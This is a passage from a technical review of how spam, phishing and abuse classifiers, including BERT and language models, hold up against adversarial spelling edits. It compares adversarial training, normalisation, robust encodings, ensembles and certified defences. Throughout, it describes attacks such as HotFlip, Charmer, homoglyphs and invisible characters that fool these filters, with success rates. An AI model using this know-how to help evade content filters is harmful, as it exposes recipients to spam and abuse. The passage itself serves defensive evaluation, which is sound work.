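Developers can still use stored messages to check whether a new filter would catch spam that got past the old one, and to compare several filters on the same text. Many senders reuse successful spellings, so stored messages are a reasonable test for bulk campaigns whose senders do not adapt, at least until the spellings change.

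The results can be misleading, though, if the stored edits were tailored to the old filter. The transfer tests described earlier showed that such edits often fail against another model, even one that wasn't trained on edited text. A new filter trained only on ordinary messages may therefore also do much better on the stored attacks. To measure what the edited copies contribute, the developer should train a second new filter without them and compare the two. This is less of a concern in Salman and colleagues' test, because they apparently didn't tailor their edits to BERT.

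Ebrahimi and colleagues ran new attacks on their news classifier after several kinds of training. For the main version, they used HotFlip to create new adversarial examples after every training step, changing 20% of the characters in each text. To save time, they calculated the gradients once per text and made all the substitutions together. The test attack also used only substitutions, but it was stronger than the training attack because it chose them one after another with a beam search.

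| Training | Errors on unaltered text | Success rate of the fresh attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.3% | 98.2% | 1.7% |
| Small shifts in the character vectors | 8.0% | 87.4% | 11.6% |
| Edits found by trying random characters | 8.6% | 95.6% | 4.0% |
| Edits chosen by HotFlip | 7.7% | 69.3% | 28.3% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming the success rate covers only texts the classifier had labelled correctly. Training with HotFlip's edits gave the best protection and slightly improved accuracy on unaltered text, but the attack still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time. Ebrahimi and colleagues consider the remaining error rate unacceptable and attribute it mainly to the stronger search used in the test.

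Augmentation with random character edits lowered the attack's success rate by only 2.5 points. This result matters most here because many spam and phishing augmentation recipes use random edits. Sajad U P's large improvement under random noise therefore may not carry over to deliberate attacks. However, the comparison used only one character-level news classifier, and the attacker had access to its weights. An attacker without that access would probably succeed less often.

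Small shifts in the character vectors did better than random edits but much worse than HotFlip's edits, possibly because a single edit can move a word's representation much further than a small shift does. In an example from the same paper, changing "local" to "loral" moved the network's representation of the word so far that its closest neighbours included "moral" and "coral". Cohen and colleagues observed such large movements for broken tokens, and this example shows that they can also occur in a character-level network.

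Retraining worked much better for the toxicity detectors of Bespalov and colleagues. After they trained their tweet detector on examples from the ToxicTrap attack, the attack's success rate fell from 72% to 11%, and the average share of words it changed rose from 19% to 33%. A tweet with a third of its words altered may no longer convey the original insult. The gain depended on how the attack ranked words. A version that ranked them by deleting each one in turn still succeeded 22% of the time against a detector trained on that version's examples.

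When Bespalov and colleagues took the training examples from five other attacks, ToxicTrap's success rate fell further, to 6%. They describe ToxicTrap as unseen but suggest that it may share patterns with the attacks used for training. An attack can be new to a detector even if the training examples included every type of edit it makes. ToxicTrap also combines character edits with synonyms, so the result doesn't show how much protection the detector gained against misspellings alone.

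The detector may also have become more inclined to label tweets offensive, which would make it harder to attack. After training on the five attacks, its average recall over the three classes on unaltered tweets fell from 0.71 to 0.64. After training on ToxicTrap's own examples, it was 0.72. For many platforms, the improvement from 11% to 6% would probably not justify the worse classification of ordinary tweets that came with it.

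Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT against character edits alone, using single edits chosen by Charmer. Their training objective, TRADES, also penalises different outputs for a text and its edited version, much like the consistency loss described earlier. This training reduced the share of texts that one edit could flip from 64.0% to 20.3%, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered texts from 92.4% to 87.2%. Overall, the retrained model classified about 69% of all texts correctly under attack, compared with 33% for the ordinary model.

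This gain is substantial, but it applies to attackers who make one edit. When allowed up to ten edits, Charmer fooled an ordinary BERT model on the same collection every time, using an average of 1.5 edits. A sender can easily misspell two or three words, so the one-edit result probably understates how often an attacker would succeed against the retrained model.

Jezabek and Singh trained only one part of the classifier on edited text, a replacement for the component that splits text into pieces and turns the pieces into vectors. They trained it on 64,000 sentences from books, some with inserted, deleted or swapped letters and added or missing spaces, to produce the vectors that BERT would assign to the clean sentence. A developer can attach it to an existing BERT classifier without retraining the classifier. The training needs no spam or abuse labels, because BERT's vectors for the clean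 sentences serve as the correct answers.

They then attacked the modified classifiers with the same kinds of edit. The attack could change up to ten words in each text, with one edit per word and up to four attempts to find each edit. The table gives the accuracy on 500 texts from each collection.

| Texts | Ordinary BERT, unaltered | Ordinary BERT, attacked | Modified BERT, unaltered | Modified BERT, attacked |
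|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 88.0% | 58.6% | 86.8% | 69.0% |
| Short film-review texts (SST-2) | 91.4% | 38.8% | 86.2% | 56.8% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 95.2% | 70.4% | 95.2% | 89.8% |

The new component prevented most of the damage on business reviews without reducing accuracy on unaltered text. On the short texts, the attack still reduced accuracy by about a third, and accuracy on unaltered text fell by five points. The component might therefore help less with text messages and abusive comments, which are also short, than the result for business reviews suggests.

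A fresh attack that succeeds proves that someone can fool the filter, but if it fails, a more thorough search might still succeed. In Jezabek and Singh's tests on business reviews, the modified BERT was 88.6% accurate when the attack could not change spaces and 89.8% accurate when it could. A complete search could never do worse with more options, so the four attempts per word must have missed some successful edits. The accuracies in the table are therefore upper limits on the classifiers' accuracy against these edits.

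Most spammers can't run a search as good as Charmer's or HotFlip's. How far they can exploit a retrained filter depends largely on how many versions of a message they test. Suppose a filter catches 79.7% of homoglyph spam, as BERT did after training on two other edits, and that each version has the same independent chance of getting through. A sender who tests five versions then has a 68% chance of finding one that passes. If the filter catches 99.5%, the chance is about 2.5% with five versions and 39% with 100. The outcomes aren't actually independent, since some messages are much easier to disguise than others, but the calculation shows why a high detection rate on stored messages protects well against a sender who makes a few attempts and much less against one who can automate them.

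## False alarms on legitimate messages

After training on edited spam, Salman and colleagues' BERT filter wrongly flagged 0.82% of the 5,000 legitimate messages in the test set (about 41), up from 0.30% (about 15). Its detection rate on unaltered spam fell from 98.94% to 98.66%.

These changes matter more when spam is rare. The next table applies the same rates to 100,000 messages, of which 5,000 are unedited spam.

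| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Spam caught | 4,947 | 4,933 |
| Legitimate messages flagged | 285 | 779 |
| Precision | 94.6% | 86.4% |

About one in seven flagged messages is now legitimate, up from one in 18. Someone who receives 20 legitimate messages a day would have about 60 flagged in a year instead of 22. If only 1% of messages were spam, precision would fall from 77% to 55%.

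The increase in false alarms is too large to be explained by which messages happened to be in the test. With 5,000 legitimate messages, the true false-alarm rate after retraining is probably between 0.6% and 1.1%, which would put precision in the example between 82% and 90%. But the paper reports only one training run of each version, and another run might have produced a larger or smaller increase.

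The filter flagged more legitimate messages and also missed more unaltered spam, so it had become slightly worse at telling the two apart, not just more likely to flag any message. An operator could raise the threshold to bring false alarms back down, but the filter would then miss even more spam.

Whether retraining is worth the extra false alarms depends on how much spam contains edits that the old filter misses. Retraining helped most against homoglyphs, raising detection from 41.3% to 99.5%. In the example, the retrained filter would catch one more spam message for each additional false alarm if about 17% of the spam contained homoglyphs. If losing a legitimate message is ten times as bad as receiving spam, roughly Graham's estimate, retraining wouldn't be worthwhile even if all the spam contained homoglyphs. Salman and colleagues cite an estimate that spam makes up as much as 35% of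 text messages worldwide. At that level, retraining would be worthwhile once about a sixth of the spam contained homoglyphs.

### When only the spam is edited

Salman and colleagues add artificial misspellings only to the spam in their training data, as do Chiper and Ionescu. *SpamDam* (2024) also edits only spam. It trains on edited copies of 5% of the spam in a collection of text messages and tests robustness on edited copies of another 250 spam messages. A model trained this way can reduce its loss by treating odd spelling itself as a sign of spam, which machine-learning researchers call a shortcut, without learning to recognise the disguised words.

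A naive Bayes calculation shows how strong the shortcut could become. Suppose the training set contains 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages, and 5% of each contain an odd spelling. If the filter checks for odd spellings, it gives them the weight

w = ln [share of spam with an odd spelling / share of legitimate messages with one].

The last column below adds this weight to the four-word filter's score for "Are yuo free now?", a friend's question with an ordinary typo. This calculation assumes that "are" and "yuo" have no other effect and that the rest of the filter stays the same.

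| Edited copies added | Spam with odd spelling | Legitimate with odd spelling | Weight w | Spam probability of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 0 | 0.43 |
| One copy of 10% of the spam | 14% | 5% | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| One copy of 40% of the spam | 32% | 5% | 1.9 | 0.83 |
| Nine copies of 10% of the spam | 50% | 5% | 2.3 | 0.88 |
| One copy of 40% of both classes | 32% | 32% | 0 | 0.43 |

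At a threshold of 0.5, the original filter lets the question through, but every filter trained with edits to only one class flags it. Editing both classes at the same rate removes the problem, because odd spelling then doesn't indicate either class.

Neural classifiers can learn a narrower rule, such as treating an odd spelling as suspicious only near words like "prize". Honest senders rarely write "fr3e" or put a Cyrillic letter in an English word, so a filter can reasonably treat such spellings as suspicious. The risk of false alarms is greatest for edits that resemble honest mistakes, such as swapped letters, missing letters and stray spaces. Even invisible characters have legitimate uses, for example in Persian spelling and in many emoji.

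Two results described earlier are consistent with a shortcut but don't prove that one exists. The retrained BERT caught most kinds of edited spam more often than unedited spam, and the retrained CharGRU did better on attacked mail than the original network did on clean mail. The BERT difference is at most about seven messages, and the version trained on only two edits didn't show it.

The BERT test also provides some evidence that the model does not simply flag every unusual spelling. It flagged only 0.82% of the legitimate messages, even though part of the collection comes from the National University of Singapore and many of those texts use shorthand such as "u" for "you". However, the training set contained messages from the same sources, so BERT could have learned that this shorthand is harmless and still flag new misspellings.

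Two averages in the paper allow an estimate of CharGRU's false positive rate. One weights the phishing and legitimate classes equally, and the other weights each class by its number of emails. If 47% of the test emails were phishing, these averages imply that the original network flagged about 2.7% of legitimate emails and the retrained one 1.5% to 2%. The estimates are rough because the paper's figures don't fully agree with one another.

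This apparent improvement doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the legitimate emails in the test contained no edits. Chiper and Ionescu show one legitimate email that a network flagged as phishing. It contained computer code, and they attribute the error to its many symbols, capitalised terms and irregular patterns. They don't say whether the network had trained on edited emails.

### Tests that include harmless text

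Neither team reports applying its edits to legitimate messages. The clearest measurement of false alarms after training on disguised text comes from Chinese abuse detection. In *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, a few examples of disguised abuse, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. The first three columns of figures are detection rates for three disguises: splitting a character into its components, replacing characters with the first letters of their pinyin spelling, and using emoji.

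| Version | Split characters | Pinyin initials | Emoji | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 59.0% | 50.5% | 73.5% | 2.7% |
| Examples in the prompt | 87.1% | 92.5% | 88.4% | 4.0% |
| Fine-tuned on 10 examples | 98.1% | 98.6% | 95.1% | 30.6% |

Fine-tuning on 20 or 40 examples gave similar results, with false positive rates of 32.8% and 31.3%. If one post in twenty were abusive and disguised with split characters, fine-tuning on ten examples would reduce precision from 53% to 14%. The harmless posts that the fine-tuned model flagged included one whose author used emoji to admire someone who runs five kilometres a day and joked that their own leg would break.

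This experiment shows that a high detection rate on disguised abuse can hide a very large increase in false alarms. It is weaker evidence that the model learned a spelling shortcut, because Yang and colleagues did not disguise the harmless test sentences. They also don't state how many of the fine-tuning examples were abusive. If most were, the model may have learned to answer "toxic" more often, whatever the spelling. Forty examples are also very few compared with the thousands of edited copies in the spam experiments.

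*A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) describes a test of Perspective's newer model, which reads text as bytes. A program edited both toxic and harmless comments, replacing letters (an "a" could become "4" or "@") and removing some vowels. The researchers measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. These edits lowered the model's AUC, but fine-tuning on comments with a 30% replacement rate restored it to 86.0%, its level on clean text. A second model, mT5-small, recovered to 84.5%, 2.1 points below its original level.

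Since harmless comments contained the same kinds of edits, the byte model could not have recovered by treating odd spelling as a sign of abuse. This is good evidence that training on disguised text can help a model recognise the words themselves. But AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so if the edits raised every score by the same amount, AUC would not change, even though more harmless comments would cross a fixed threshold.

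Sajad U P also edited both phishing and legitimate emails. Even if every error his best detector made at 10% character noise had been a false alarm, it would have flagged at most about 5% of the legitimate emails. The actual rate could be much lower. He did not train a detector with edits to only one class for comparison.

*HateCheck* (2020), a widely used set of tests for hate-speech detectors, does not measure false alarms on misspelled harmless text. Its five tests with altered spellings, such as missing characters and digits for letters, all use hateful sentences, so a detector that labelled every misspelled sentence hateful would get a perfect score on them. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the approach to other languages and adapts the spelling tests to Arabic and Mandarin, again with hateful text. Adding the same misspellings to the harmless sentences already in these collections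 would be an easy way to measure such false alarms.

### Who writes unusual spellings

The average false positive rate can hide a much higher rate among a small group of messages. Retraining BERT raised the overall rate from 0.3% to 0.82%. If 5% of legitimate messages contain unusual spellings and all the additional false alarms fell on them, their rate would rise from 0.3% to 10.7%. This example is hypothetical because Salman and colleagues don't say which messages the retrained filter flagged.

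People who text informally risk having their messages flagged. Salman and colleagues found that two of the phone apps tended to flag casual messages containing words such as "offer" or "free". Those apps may never have been trained on edited spam, so informal writing can cause false alarms even without augmentation. In a test of hate-speech detectors, *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026) reports that added abbreviations and slang hardly affected F1, while random character errors lowered it much more. Familiar shorthand may therefore be less likely than a one-off typo to trigger a false alarm, but F1 can stay stable while false positives rise if the detector also misses less abuse.

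Some disguises look the same as ordinary text. Yang and colleagues note that the pinyin initials "SR" can stand for "kill someone" (*sha ren*) or "birthday" (*sheng ri*). They also count Traditional Chinese characters as a disguise for text in Simplified characters, although Traditional characters are standard in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau. With Chinese instructions, GPT-4o detected 81.3% of the original abusive sentences and 93.7% after they were converted to Traditional characters. With English instructions, detection fell slightly after conversion. If the higher rate reflects a general tendency to flag Traditional characters, harmless posts from those places would also be more likely to be flagged, but the researchers did not test this.

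Abuse detectors can also raise false alarms on dialect. According to the error notes in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025), tweets in African American English often contained a respelled racial slur without appearing abusive. These are informal notes on samples, so they don't show how often detectors wrongly flag such tweets. Training on respelled slurs labeled "abusive" could make these false alarms more common, unless the training data also include harmless uses of the same spellings.

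People who quote or censor a slur also risk having their messages flagged. *Checking HateCheck* (2022) lists 81 harmless test sentences with reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves, and 173 that quote hate speech to condemn it. A developer could use such sentences to check whether augmentation has made a detector too likely to flag messages for certain words, regardless of how they are used.

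Second-language writers may spell an English word as it sounds to them, and dyslexic writers often omit or reorder letters. Their mistakes overlap with the phonetic spellings, deletions and swaps that developers add to spam. Neither Salman and colleagues nor Chiper and Ionescu report false positives for these writers separately, so the size of the effect on them is unknown.

### Comparing one-sided and two-sided training

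A direct test would apply the same edits to legitimate messages and compare filters that differ only in which classes they saw edited:

1. Train one filter on ordinary messages, one with edited copies of spam, and one with edited copies of both classes.
2. Give the first two filters unedited duplicates in place of the missing edited copies, so that all three train on the same number of messages from each class.
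3. Set each filter's threshold to give the same false positive rate on unedited legitimate messages.
4. Measure false positives on edited legitimate messages and detection on edited spam.

The duplicates in the second step matter because augmenting only one class also changes the class proportions. If Salman and colleagues made nine copies of each selected message, spam grew from about 37% to 53% of their training set. That increase alone could make a filter more likely to flag messages.

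The edits to legitimate messages must also match the edits to spam in number and position. Legitimate messages contain fewer spam keywords, so a program that edits only listed keywords would leave many legitimate messages unchanged, and the amount of editing would again reveal the class. For abuse detectors, the labels on edited copies of harmless messages also need checking, since deleting one letter from "shirt" produces a swear word.

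If the filter trained on edited spam alone flags many more of the edited legitimate messages than the filter trained on both classes, it has learned to treat misspelling as evidence of spam. If the two rates are similar, the additional false alarms have another cause. The filter trained on both classes may catch somewhat less edited spam because it can no longer use misspelling as evidence, so the comparison should report detection rates as well as false alarm rates. To distinguish false positive rates of 0.8% and 1.2% reliably, each filter would need about 10,000 edited legitimate messages. Testing the filters on real messages from dyslexic and second-language writers as well would show whether the result holds for mistakes people actually make.

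## Other defences and how they compare with augmentation

Augmentation changes what a filter learns without altering the incoming message. Other defences clean the message first, change how the filter represents it, or change how the system decides whether it is spam or abuse.

| Defence | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | raw text | text in a standard set of characters |
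| Spelling correction | misspelled text | text made of known words |
| Robust encoding | a word | a code that similar spellings share |
| Ensemble | the verdicts of several filters | one verdict |
| Certified defence | a message | a verdict, and a number of edits that cannot change it |
| Language model | a message and instructions | a verdict |

### Cleaning the characters

The simplest form of normalisation deletes invisible characters. If the original message had none, this restores it exactly, and the filter's detection rate returns to its level on unaltered spam. The open RoBERTa model that caught 17.6% of the spam with invisible characters would catch 99.7% again, without retraining. The mail service can clean a copy for the filter and deliver the original, which leaves emoji and Persian spelling intact for the recipient. However, the cleaning program needs a complete list of invisible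 characters, and it has to carry out backspaces instead of deleting them, because deleting the backspace from "frx", backspace, "ee" leaves "frxee" instead of "free".

Unicode also defines a conversion called NFKC, which replaces variants of a character with its ordinary form. It turns the wide Latin letters used in East Asian text and the bold letters meant for mathematics into plain ones. But it leaves the Cyrillic "а" unchanged, because Unicode treats it as a separate letter, not a variant of the Latin "a". It doesn't remove zero-width spaces either.

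Reversing homoglyph substitutions requires a table of look-alikes, such as the one published with Unicode Technical Standard 39. The table maps look-alike characters to one representative so that a program can tell whether two strings could be confused. This doesn't always produce normal spelling. The table replaces "m" with "rn", so a developer who uses it unchanged must convert the training messages in the same way. It also maps the digit "1" to "l", which repairs "c1aim" but turns "pr1ze" into "prlze". It doesn't map "3" to "e", because the two don't look similar enough. A developer can add that mapping, but must then keep it from altering prices and names such as "mp3".

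A look-alike table damages text in other languages if it is applied to every message. The Russian word "сор" ("litter") would become the English "cop". Converting only words that mix two alphabets avoids this, but misses English words written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes.

Normalisation also discards evidence. In Graham's mailbox, "V1agra" was a stronger sign of spam than "Viagra", and a filter given only the corrected word cannot use that difference. The normaliser could pass the number of characters it changed to the filter as an extra feature. This carries little risk for Cyrillic letters inside English words, but counting ordinary typos brings back the false alarms caused by treating odd spelling as suspicious.

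### Cleaning rules against augmentation at Facebook

In *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation* (2022), Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues compared cleaning rules with training on edited text. Their classifier was built to detect engagement bait, Facebook posts in which people ask for likes, comments or shares. They identified ten types of edit from public posts and earlier research, and assigned each to one of three defences.

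| Edit | "share" becomes | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol between all letters | s.h.a.r.e | separator rule |
| Space between all letters | s h a r e | separator rule |
| Zero-width space between all letters | share (looks the same) | separator rule |
| Look-alike character | sharê | character table |
| Several characters that form a letter | SH/\RE | character table |
| Stray punctuation | shar!e | word vectors |
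| Random space | sha re | word vectors |
| Neighbouring key | sharr | word vectors |
| Swap | sahre | word vectors |
| Repeated or missing vowels | sharee | word vectors |

The separator rule first joins neighbouring single-character fragments, then finds words in which the same symbol alternates with the letters. The first step would also turn "got a B" into "got aB". The second, as the paper describes it, applies only if at least half of a word's characters are symbols. That would miss "s.h.a.r.e", which has four dots and five letters, so the program presumably differs a little from the description. The character table combines Unicode's list of look-alikes with 38 combinations such as "()" for "o".

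For the other five edits, the researchers developed word vectors that depend on spelling. They grouped the vocabulary by edit distance and picked one word from each group, about 385 in all. They then described any word *a* by its similarity to each of these reference words *b*:

similarity(a, b) = length of the shorter word / edit distance

The similarity of two identical words is twice their length. With "free", "prize" and "claim" as reference words, "free" becomes (8, 1.33, 0.8) and "fr3e" becomes (4, 1.33, 0.8), which points in nearly the same direction. A small neural network converts these numbers into a vector that also reflects nearby words. However, different words with similar spellings, such as "probable" and "provable", can get the same description.

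For the test, the researchers applied a randomly chosen edit to every word of more than two characters. The next table gives the AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5. FastText here builds word vectors from short runs of characters.

| Classifier | Unaltered posts | Edited posts |
|---|---|---|
| FastText | 0.790 | 0.635 |
| FastText, trained on edited posts | 0.786 | 0.649 |
| FastText with cleaning rules | 0.792 | 0.751 |
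| FastText with both | 0.787 | 0.750 |
| BERT | 0.713 | 0.612 |
| BERT with cleaning rules | 0.714 | 0.649 |
| New word vectors with cleaning rules | 0.704 | 0.673 |

The rules recovered three-quarters of FastText's loss without reducing its performance on unaltered posts. Training on edited posts recovered less than a tenth, and gave no further gain when combined with the rules. This is the most direct comparison of the two approaches, but it favours the rules, because they had been written to undo half of the edit types in the test. The edited posts also seem to have been used only to train the word vectors. The classifier on top of them seems to have learned from ordinary posts, whereas augmentation normally trains the classifier on edited posts too.

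The new vectors' performance fell less under attack than that of the others, but it was lower to begin with. FastText with the same rules did better on both sets of posts. Bhalerao and colleagues don't report how the new vectors perform without the rules, so the vectors' own contribution is unclear.

### Correcting the spelling

A spelling corrector replaces a misspelled word with the most likely known word. Lee and Ng's 2005 system for spam worked this way. Often several words fit a misspelling equally well if only spelling is considered. Bhalerao and colleagues counted 26 dictionary words one character away from "like". Pruthi and colleagues therefore trained a recurrent network in 2019 that reads the whole sentence and predicts the intended words. The network receives each word's first letter, its last letter, and the letters in between without their order, so "probelm" gives it the same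 input as "problem", but "rpoblem" gives it a different one.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues placed this corrector in front of a BERT sentiment classifier and attacked the combination with Charmer. They also tested the robust encodings that Jones and colleagues published in 2020, described below. The studies that introduced these two defences had set five limits on the attacker, who could not edit a word twice, change its first letter, change its last letter, edit words of fewer than four letters, or use anything except lower-case English letters, which ruled out spaces, digits and punctuation. The table gives Charmer's success rate with all five limits, with one lifted, and with none.

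| Limits on the attacker | Spelling corrector | Robust encoding |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| Words may be edited twice | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| Short words may be edited | 74.6% | 1.0% |
| Last letters may be edited | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| First letters may be edited | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Other characters allowed | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

Rules against changing first and last letters have some basis in how people read, so an attacker who ignores them makes the text harder to read. Attackers have no comparable reason to avoid adding spaces or digits. Senders have written "fr3e" and "cl aim" for decades, and a defence that fails against such edits isn't much use in a spam filter. Without such limits, Charmer even needed fewer edits on average against the corrector than against BERT alone (1.28 compared with 1.47). One edit can make the corrector choose a wrong word, which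 the classifier then treats as genuine.

The corrector also lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 92.4% to 88.5%, and the robust encoding lowered it to 83.9%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is more promising, but their evidence is uneven because they allowed the attacker one edit when testing adversarial training and up to ten when testing the correctors.

### Giving similar spellings the same input

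A robust encoding groups words with their possible misspellings and gives the classifier one code for the whole group. If "free" and all its allowed misspellings are in one group, none of those misspellings can affect the classifier. But groups overlap. "Free" and "flee" can both become "fxee", so a strict method has to merge their groups. "Free" and "fare" can both become "frae", and "fare" and "fire" can both become "fxre", so "fare" and "fire" join the same group. Jones and colleagues' second method keeps the groups tighter but leaves some misspellings outside the right one.

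Jezabek and Singh compared both methods with MockingBERT, their BERT add-on described earlier. It reads a message character by character, estimates where each word piece ends and produces a vector for that piece. An ambiguous misspelling can get a vector between those of two candidate words, without committing to either word. The table shows accuracy on the short film-review texts.

| Classifier | Unaltered | Attacked, spaces left alone | Attacked, spaces included |
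|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.4% | 42.2% | 38.8% |
| Robust encoding, strict groups | 69.4% | 64.6% | 27.4% |
| Robust encoding, tighter groups | 75.8% | 72.6% | 33.8% |
| MockingBERT | 86.2% | 57.0% | 56.8% |

The robust encoding is clearly better than MockingBERT when the attacker doesn't edit spaces. When the attacker does, it performs worse than undefended BERT, because it processes "cl aim" as two separate words. MockingBERT was trained on text with added and missing spaces, and these edits have almost no effect on its performance. Neither defence was designed for homoglyphs, so both would need a look-alike table to normalise the text first.

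Character and byte models don't use word lists, but their results are mixed, as described earlier. They can also be very small. The CharGRU phishing detector has about 50,000 weights and takes nine milliseconds per email on a laptop. It recognises 95 characters. It reads only the first 1,500 characters of an email, so a sender could put the phishing text after a long harmless opening.

Chinese spam needs a different measure of similarity, because senders swap whole characters for others that look or sound alike. GCC-Spam, the filter by Wang and colleagues, gives each character a code for its shape (layout, strokes and corners) and another for its sound (initial, final and tone). It scores how closely two characters match on each code and takes the higher score as their similarity. The filter then represents each character by the average vector of all characters similar to it, with common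 characters counting more. A substitute is usually similar to many of the same characters as the original, so it gets a similar vector even if it never occurred in the training spam. The averaging also makes it harder to tell apart unrelated characters that sound alike, which are common in Chinese.

The full system, including its generator of disguised spam, was 97.5% accurate, compared with 97.2% for the version that renewed its augmented data after every epoch. That version used the same similarity network, so the comparison doesn't show what the network contributes. The full system caught slightly more spam (98.0% against 97.3%) but also flagged more legitimate messages (3.6% against 3.0%). This could simply mean that it was more likely to flag any message. The paper has no separate test on disguised spam.

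### Combining several filters

Edits that fool one filter often fail against another, so using several at once may help. Salman and colleagues tested three rules for combining filters: flag a message if at least one filter flags it, if more than half do, or only if all do. Their main ensemble combined fastText, the LSTM and BERT. In a second version, they replaced BERT with the one retrained only on inserted letters and invisible characters, so homoglyphs were still an edit it had not been trained on. The next table gives detection rates, with the fully retrained BERT for comparison.

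| Filters and rule | Unaltered | Space | Invisible | Homoglyph | Legitimate flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, one vote | 99.7% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 83.4% | 2.86% |
| Three, majority | 99.2% | 80.1% | 76.8% | 45.4% | not reported |
| Three with partly retrained BERT, one vote | 99.7% | 97.2% | 98.7% | 88.6% | 2.94% |
| Same three, majority | 99.2% | 83.2% | 78.9% | 48.6% | not reported |
| Seven, one vote | 99.7% | 96.9% | 96.2% | 85.0% | 11.36% |
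| Seven, majority | 89.0% | 32.9% | 20.2% | 17.6% | not reported |
| BERT retrained on every edit | 97.9% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 99.5% | 0.82% |

The partly retrained BERT caught 79.7% of messages edited with homoglyphs alone and 88.6% together with the other two filters. If the three filters made their mistakes independently, they would have caught about 96%, so some edited messages must be hard for all of them. The fully retrained BERT did much better, with fewer false alarms, but it had trained on homoglyphs. An ensemble is therefore most useful against edits the developer hasn't thought of, while augmentation is better for known ones.

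Majority voting fails because four of the seven filters (the SVM, the random forest, LightGBM and the CNN) rely on word lists and miss most edited spam. The other three can't reach a majority without a vote from one of these four, however high their confidence scores. Adding more filters that rely on word lists makes the problem worse.

The one-vote rule also flags every legitimate message that any member flags. At a false positive rate of 2.94%, if one message in twenty is spam, about a third of the flagged messages are legitimate. The figure of 11.36% for seven filters is doubtful, because an ensemble's false positive rate under this rule can't exceed the sum of its members' rates, which is only 6.4%. The two sets of figures must come from different versions of the filters or different test messages. It is therefore uncertain how much going from three filters to seven raises the false positive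 rate, but the table shows almost no benefit from the larger ensemble.

Salman and colleagues recommend majority or unanimous voting for bank alerts and one-time passwords, where a blocked message does the most harm. Both rules should produce few false alarms, but more than half of spam written with homoglyphs would get past them. The study also did not compare the ensemble with a single retrained BERT whose threshold was lowered until it, too, flagged 2.94% of legitimate messages. That BERT might catch as much spam without the other two filters.

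### Guarantees for a number of edits

All these results depend on the attack used, and a better attack may succeed where another failed. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that no attack within a given edit distance, called the certified radius, can change how the classifier labels a particular message.

One method is randomised deletion. The system makes many copies of the message, deletes each character with probability *p*, classifies the copies and takes the majority verdict. Suppose that a share *q* of the copies is flagged as spam, and that an attacker substitutes *r* characters. With probability pʳ, all the substituted characters are among those deleted, and the copy is then the same as one made from the original message. The share of flagged copies can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ, and the verdict stands as long as

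q − (1 − pʳ) > ½.

Insertions and deletions do no more damage than substitutions, so the guarantee covers all three. With q = 0.99, deleting half the characters gives no guarantee, deleting 80% gives a guarantee against up to three edits, and deleting 90% gives one against up to six. But deleting 90% of a 160-character text message leaves about 16 characters, too few for almost any filter to recognise spam.

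The method works better on long inputs. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced it for detecting malicious software and reports 91% certified accuracy at a radius of 128 bytes. A program file can lose nearly all its bytes and still contain enough evidence to classify it, which isn't true of a text message. *CERT-ED* (2024) adapts the method to text classification. Deleting whole words keeps the remaining ones readable, and a misspelled word counts as one edit however many letters have changed. A space added inside a word counts as two edits, because it replaces one word with two. In either form, the filter has to classify hundreds or thousands of copies of each message.

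The second method limits how far one edit can move the score. If no single edit can change the score by more than K (a Lipschitz constant), a message that scores m above the threshold stays flagged after any number of edits below m/K. The four-word filter gives "Claim free prize now" a score of 2.2 and flags scores above zero. If each edit can only turn one word into an unknown one, the most an edit can remove is the 2.0 for "free", and since 2.2/2.0 = 1.1, the message is guaranteed to stay flagged after one edit. If the attacker can also delete spaces, the single edit that produces "freeprize" removes 3.5, which is more than the message's 2.2 margin, so the guarantee no longer holds.

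*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025), by Abad Rocamora and others, calculates such limits for convolutional networks that read characters, and trains the networks to keep them small. One pass through the network gives both the verdict and the radius, so the method needs far less computation than randomised deletion. On news items, verified accuracy, the share of items that the network classifies correctly and for which provably no allowed edit can change the verdict, was 38.8% for one edit and 13.9% for two. Real robustness may be higher than these figures, whereas tests with attacks can only overestimate it.

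A radius of one or two is small for spam, since a sender can easily misspell three words. It gives no protection against invisible characters, because a sender can insert hundreds without changing how the message looks. Removing these characters before classification makes the guarantee more meaningful, since readers might notice the edits that remain.

### Language models as spam filters

A general language model can classify a message from instructions alone, without training on labelled spam. Chiper and Ionescu tested Llama 3.2 (3.2 billion weights) and their retrained CharGRU on 1,000 attacked emails. Llama was 76.8% accurate and CharGRU 94.9%. On a laptop without a graphics processor, Llama took 7.6 seconds per email, about 800 times as long as CharGRU.

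The accuracy comparison is uneven because CharGRU had trained on emails from the same collections and on tens of thousands of copies edited by the same attack, while Llama received only a prompt. The paper is inconsistent about whether that prompt contained attacked examples, and it gives no result for Llama on unedited emails. Llama may have handled the misspellings well but applied a different definition of phishing, particularly as the collection labels ordinary advertising spam as phishing.

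The published averages imply that about 60% of the emails belonged to one class, and that Llama classified only 64% of that class correctly, compared with 96% of the other. Chiper and Ionescu don't say which class was larger, so Llama either missed more than a third of the phishing emails or flagged more than a third of the legitimate ones. These two errors would need opposite corrections.

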